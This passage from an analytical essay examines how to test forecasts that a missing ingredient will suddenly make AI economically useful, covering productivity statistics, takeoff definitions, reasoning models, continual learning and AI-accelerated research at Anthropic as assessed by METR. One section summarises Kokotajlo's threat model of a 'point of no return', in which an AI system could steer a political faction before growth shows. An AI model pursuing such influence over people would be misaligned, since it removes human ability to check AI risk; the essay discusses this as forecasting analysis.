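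For an 80 per cent chance of detection within two years, AI would have to add about 2.6 points a year. By 2030, GDP growth in the substantial scenario is more than 2.6 points above normal. Two years without a detectable rise would therefore be strong evidence against an enormous and rapid effect on the economy, but almost no evidence for or against a one-off gain of 5 per cent.

If a jump in AI capability takes a long time to affect productivity, flat productivity soon afterwards is only weak evidence against the jump, and a good year is only weak evidence for it. When a real jump has a 10 per cent chance of showing up in the data, a positive result raises the probability of a jump only from 50 to 67 per cent.

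These ratios compare a jump with no improvement. If the alternative is a steady climb to the same level, the ratio is close to 1 whatever the national data show.

### Crediting the wrong ingredient

An older ingredient's delayed gains can be mistaken for the effect of a new one, as in the bookkeeping office. Suppose the ingredient from year 0 spreads as before, and a celebrated new one arrives at the end of year 4 but adds nothing. The old ingredient adds an average of 0.37 points a year to growth in the two years before the new one arrives and 0.58 points in the two years after. A before-and-after comparison would make the new ingredient appear to add the extra 0.2 points. If it had arrived at the end of year 8, the same comparison would make it appear to slow growth by 0.2 points.

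National data are too noisy to show differences this small, but the same mistake is possible with records from a single firm, where the gains can be much larger. The researchers at the software company described earlier found that an invented release date seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the credit for a jump. In the ten-step job described earlier, repairing one of the two weak steps raises the product only to 0.06, but repairing the other then raises it to 0.60. Whichever repair comes second seems responsible for nearly all of the gain, although it would have achieved little alone. A forecaster who had named that repair could fairly claim to have predicted the jump, but would have been wrong to think it was the only one needed.

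### Smooth output from uneven progress

Steady growth in output is also weak evidence that AI has improved steadily. Suppose AI improves only in leaps, one every four years, each worth 5 per cent of output. If each leap spreads along the same curve as before, AI eventually adds between about 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. The same progress spread evenly would add 1.25 points each year. Ordinary variation in growth would make the two histories almost impossible to tell apart.

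The way economists combine prices can also make a jump look smaller. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't, and keep buying both in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much as before. If AI makes it 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys 2.0 times as much. The second price cut is a thousand times larger, but it raises measured output by only another 10 per cent.

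Economists also disagree about how much growth a given level of AI would bring. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the study that attributes only 5.2 per cent of the variance to disagreement about capabilities. Participants asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 predicted GDP growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2025. If they are right, GDP growth could stay within its familiar range even after such rapid progress.

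### Should output define a slow takeoff?

Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one where the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within any single year. To double in four years, an economy must grow about 19 per cent a year. Even at the extreme scenario's 2030 growth rate, GDP would take four and a half years to double. Today's arguments are over a few tenths of a percentage point of productivity growth, which is far too little to test Christiano's prediction.

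A takeoff can also count as fast by this definition when AI's output has grown at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that even if AI develops gradually, it might have little effect on GDP until it is about to overtake the rest of the economy. A reply, apparently by Christiano, works out the boundary between slow and fast takeoffs if AI is a perfect substitute for human workers.

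Suppose people produce 1 unit a year and AI's output triples every year, from 0.01 to 0.04, 0.11, 0.33, 1 and then 3. Total output roughly doubles over the first four years, from 1.01 to 2, and doubles again in the fifth, from 2 to 4, so tripling is about the borderline for a fast takeoff. If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 0.5 to 2 and the total from 1.5 to 3. The total grew only from about 1.0 to 1.5 in the four years before that, so this takeoff is fast by the definition.

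The reply's writer raised his probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, but expected most such cases to fall close to the boundary. He thinks AI and people will produce more together than separately, which would make AI's effects appear earlier and the takeoff slower. Another participant thinks this effect is small enough to ignore. Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster than threefold a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to AI's output, and that rate may not last, but such growth is a reason to take a fast takeoff seriously.

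Daniel Kokotajlo raises a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is mainly concerned with a "point of no return", after which people can do little to reduce the danger from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the advances responsible and the delays that follow might differ. He argues that anyone who expects the two to happen at the same time has to explain why.

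He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. Replacing workers across the economy requires AI that is cheaper than they are, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day could guide a political faction. New factories and products also take years to build. He draws a parallel with European empires, which already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world economic growth picked up around 1850, though he warns against relying heavily on this comparison. Jones makes the related argument that weak links in the economy slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can harm the whole chain.

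Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced. Christiano expects firms to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier products, so each generation could affect growth in the months or years before a much better one appears. Their disagreement depends partly on the length of the diffusion lag. Output is a reasonable early warning if firms deploy AI within months, but the warning could come too late if they take several years.

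This objection is weaker when output is used to test commercial usefulness, which is what most missing-piece forecasts are about. But one of Kokotajlo's scenarios matters for those forecasts too. In it, a government combines a country's computing centres to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. Capability has jumped, but few firms would use the system at that price, so output hardly changes. Growth comes as the price falls, which could be gradual even though the capability arrived all at once.

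## What would a fair test of a missing-piece forecast measure?

A fair test would first measure things that can change within weeks, such as scores on a fixed set of tasks. It would then check whether the improvement reaches paying customers, their output and eventually the national figures. It would set a deadline for these effects before the missing piece arrives, so that a forecaster can't blame slow diffusion indefinitely.

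### Fast measures and relevant ones

The measures that respond soonest are the weakest evidence of economic usefulness. The table ranks five measures by how long a real jump in AI capability would probably take to appear in them. The waits are rough estimates and assume that the missing piece is affordable from the start.

| Measure | Likely wait | What a rise would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
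| Scores on fixed tasks | Days to weeks | AI can do something new | Test tasks are tidier than real work, and developers can train for them |
| Paid use | Weeks to months | Customers expect AI to be worth its price | Customers may be experimenting or following fashion |
| Output of early adopters | Months to two years | Users produce more | Early adopters are unusual, and may only be taking business from rivals |
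| Industry productivity | Several years | A whole industry produces more per hour | Demand, hiring and prices also change it |
| National productivity | Five years to several decades | The whole economy produces more per hour | Ordinary variation hides all but very large effects |

Randomised trials, in which chance determines who works with AI, are also fast and can measure real work, but they cover only the tasks and people chosen.

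Total revenue growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been multiplying by three or four each year and Anthropic's by ten, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Suppose one company earns $5 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2 times in the first year and 5.8 times in the second, though neither company's growth rate has changed. A tester should therefore look at each company separately, and preferably also at how much customers use the products. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code spend an average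 of 20 hours a week with it, which is harder to dismiss as experimentation than a count of subscriptions.

Early adopters' output can also move quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws in software by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The rise probably came quickly because the flaws already existed and reporting them requires little reorganisation. Some of it may have come from organisations searching harder after the announcement, and disclosing a flaw does not fix it.

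These measures are more informative together because a real jump should show up in them roughly in order. If test scores jump but paid use stays on trend for a year or two, the missing piece probably improved test results more than it improved work. If customers spend more without producing more, they may have hit a bottleneck or bought too much. If national productivity rises while early adopters show no gain, something other than AI is probably the cause.

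### Commitments that limit the lag excuse

Before the missing piece arrives, a forecaster should name it, the measure it will affect, the size of the change and the deadline. If each measure has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a forecaster who names ten measures and claims success if any of them moves has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40).

The deadline should depend on what is being measured. Two years is more than enough time for an effect to appear in paid use, but much too short for national productivity. The assumed lag should also apply to growth as well as to flat figures. Someone who explains flat figures by a ten-year lag cannot credit this year's growth to an ingredient added last year, because such a lag implies that the growth comes mostly from older technology.

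If the forecaster says that a J-curve is hiding the gains, firms should be able to identify the unrecorded investment. A surveyor could ask how many hours staff spend on training and redesigning their work, and what the firm pays consultants for help with it. For the J-curve explanation to hold, those hours must be growing, because a steady amount of unrecorded investment doesn't keep lowering measured growth. In the later half of a J-curve, measured output recovers. If the hours stop growing and output still hasn't recovered by the deadline, the firms have probably wasted the investment.

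A further check is to compare businesses that need little reorganisation with those that need a lot. A lawyer who works alone may need only an afternoon to change how she drafts contracts, while a firm with 500 lawyers has to change its templates, reviews and billing. If AI has suddenly become much better at drafting contracts, the lone lawyer should gain first. If neither has gained by the deadline, slow reorganisation can't explain why she hasn't. If both gain in the same month, the cause may be something they share, such as a surge in demand. The comparison works best when both do the same task, because otherwise AI may just be better at one group's work.

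Finally, firms that use the new system more should gain more, and the gains should come after they start using it. A tester can check the method by repeating the analysis with an invented arrival date, as the researchers at the software company did.

### Reasoning models as a past case

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. Reasoning looked like a missing piece, and the scores since then show that these rules are hard to apply even to a well-recorded case.

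The best single record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI. A combined index is necessary because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to max out a benchmark within one to three years. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from models that took several of them, and gives each model one score. In a similar index that Epoch AI built for mathematics, the chance of a correct answer is

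1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit better succeeds 73 per cent of the time.

The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI. The best score had reached 174 by November 2026, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Ten points on the index may therefore matter much more to employers at one level than at another. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in one edition and 122 in the latest, so a forecaster should specify which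 edition will be used to judge the forecast.

Epoch AI tested whether growth in the best score had sped up by fitting a line with one bend. The best fit put the bend on 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, with growth rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 per cent interval for the bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even its latest date is more than three weeks too early to match the release.

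On its face, this counts against crediting reasoning models. But Epoch AI required the two halves of the line to meet, so the method can't show a sudden jump. If there was one, the line has to start climbing before it. Suppose scores jump by J points and then grow faster than before. Extending the new line backwards until it meets the old one puts the bend

J / (new growth rate − old growth rate)

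years before the jump. With Epoch AI's growth rates, a jump of about 3 points in September 2024 would put the bend in April. This is only approximate, because the real fit also depends on scores in between, but it shows that an April bend is compatible with a September jump.

Other evidence suggests that some of the acceleration really did come earlier. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose only 1.5 points between March 2023 and April 2024. It then rose 5 points by late May, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3. No reasoning model had come out by then. But Gemini's score is uncertain by several points, so part of this rise could be error.

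Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump. It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted scores that were not used to fit it. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the scores best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

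This is better evidence for reasoning, but it can't isolate the cause, because during the same few months developers also began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning in training. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, did not speed up, although it had only about a year of earlier data. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted individual measures well.

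The initial jump was small by historical standards. The best score rose 10 points in under seven months, from Gemini 1.5 Pro's in May 2024 to the 142.3 that OpenAI's o1 reached in December. The old growth rate would have produced nearly 5 of those points. The other 5 were equal to seven or eight months of progress at the old rate, whereas AI Impacts searched history for advances equal to ten years of progress. The faster growth rate mattered more, because an extra 7 points a year adds up to more than the initial jump within nine months.

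Even a temporary acceleration can leave a lasting gain. *METR Time Horizons* measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, AI would still handle tasks about ten times as long as it would have without the faster period.

After o1-preview, usefulness rose less abruptly than scores. Patel wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, 15 months after o1-preview, that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists predicted but useful only as fast as sceptics did. Programmers' gains rose sharply after Opus 4.5, which came 14 months after o1-preview. Reasoning therefore seems to have been important in making capabilities improve faster in some fields, but the case that it was a missing piece that suddenly made AI useful is weak. Someone who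 chose the test method after seeing the results could still call the forecast a success by allowing for a jump, or a failure by insisting on a single bend.

### What would count for and against Patel by 2030?

Patel expects progress on continual learning and hundreds of billions of dollars in AI revenue by 2030, but he expects people to still be doing some knowledge work then. He also expects rival companies to copy and slightly improve on the first breakthrough, so that no company dominates the market.

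To test this forecast, someone has to define progress on continual learning. One way would be to give an AI system and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for eight weeks, with feedback from the same supervisor, and compare how much each improves. The job should depend on local habits, as recognising cells on one laboratory's slides does. The underlying model must stay the same throughout, or improvement from a new release could be mistaken for learning. Comparing the system with a second copy that has only written notes would show how much the new learning method adds.

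The next table sets out results that would help or hurt Patel's case.

| By the end of 2030 | For Patel | Against Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Systems learn a useful amount from weeks of work, with gaps that close over several years | One release learns as well as people well before 2030, or systems learn little better than in 2025 |
| AI revenue | Reaches hundreds of billions of dollars as learning improves | Reaches that level without much progress on learning, or stays far below it despite such progress |
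| Growth in use | Speeds up most in jobs with few written records, after learning improves | Speeds up just as much in those jobs before learning improves |
| Competition | Rivals copy the breakthrough quickly | The first company's lead keeps growing for years |
| Knowledge work | People still do a substantial part of it | AI can do 95 per cent of knowledge jobs completely |

The prediction about growth in use follows from Patel's argument that his video editors' knowledge is mostly unwritten, though he has not stated it as a forecast. It is probably the best test, because most other reasons for AI revenue to grow would apply to programmers too. The revenue figure alone is a much weaker test, because Anthropic's run rate was already over $65 billion in July 2026 and would only have to triple to reach nearly $200 billion at one company. Whether revenue passes the mark by 2030 matters less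 than what happens to learning before then.

Patel expects to say in 2030 that AI still needs "X, Y, and Z" to earn trillions. He defends revising his view this way by pointing out that AI has already overcome several supposed bottlenecks, including reasoning, and still cannot do most knowledge work. That is a reasonable lesson, but almost any result short of full automation would fit his prediction. To make it testable, he would have to say what X is before continual learning arrives.

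It is harder for him to blame slow diffusion, because he argues that firms would take on a human-like AI more easily than they hire people. So if a system passes the eight-week test and is cheap, paid use should rise within a year or two. If it doesn't, his account of what holds AI back is wrong.

A forecaster who expects continual learning to cause an abrupt jump has to meet a stricter standard than Patel. Patel thinks the benefits of continual learning will grow gradually even after it appears, partly because the first thousand AI consultants would learn more from their work than the next thousand. For a missing-piece forecast to hold, AI use in poorly documented jobs would have to rise far above its earlier trend soon after a system passed the test. A steady climb from 2026 to 2030 would support Patel's view over the jump.

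### AI companies as their own first customers

AI companies can use a new model before anyone else can buy it, and their staff know how to use it. If a missing piece makes AI much more useful for research or programming, the effects should appear at these companies within months.

Anthropic has adopted its own tools very quickly. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI wrote 70 to 90 per cent of Anthropic's code, while research in *Science* put the share much lower, at about 29 per cent, among American Python functions on GitHub.

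Anthropic's research sped up much less than its code output grew. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly estimated in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September documentation for Opus 5.5.

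A company that sells the tool doesn't have to wait to buy it, so much of this gap probably comes from bottlenecks elsewhere in the research. A researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days and still have to wait for computing power to run it. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and those that are quick to set up may still fail.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that eight times as much code implies a large productivity gain for researchers. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work took half of everyone's time, coding that took no time could at most double the output of both. Code output has risen far more than that, so researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, perhaps by testing ideas they once had to choose between. Under several standard economic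 models, he finds that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could produce.

Kwa's calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. A reader of Kwa's post described a similar problem in product development, where people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Even if Kwa is right about researchers, the company's progress may not double, because it also depends on computing power.

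METR has since produced a higher estimate than Anthropic's public one. METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed researchers from August to October 2026. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a main benchmark result of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

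METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the cause of the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called that figure subjective. According to Globaia, forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculate from these numbers that AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. So on METR's central estimate, AI by itself may not yet have doubled the pace of progress.

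That estimate depends heavily on modelling choices. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of them fit about equally well. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

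Outsiders can't resolve these doubts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

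Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's or the company's. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because people can do their own tasks faster without speeding up the company's model development by the same factor. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

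To make its reports less dependent on impressions, Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each Claude did. In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, and no part was fully automated. Claude's ratings exactly matched a staff member's 59 per cent of the time, while two staff members matched each other only 35 per cent of the time. Such ratings can't show how much faster the company is progressing.

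Even these unusually good data don't show whether Anthropic had a one-off jump or moved to a faster trend. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could suggest a single step up with Mythos, while the unreleased ones point to a lasting acceleration. Globaia reports that the AI Futures Project's model predicts about two years of progress at the old rate in 2027 if the speed-up was a single step and the present pace holds, and four or five if each improvement speeds up the next. Anthropic will be able to check these predictions first, because the newest scores come from models it has not released.
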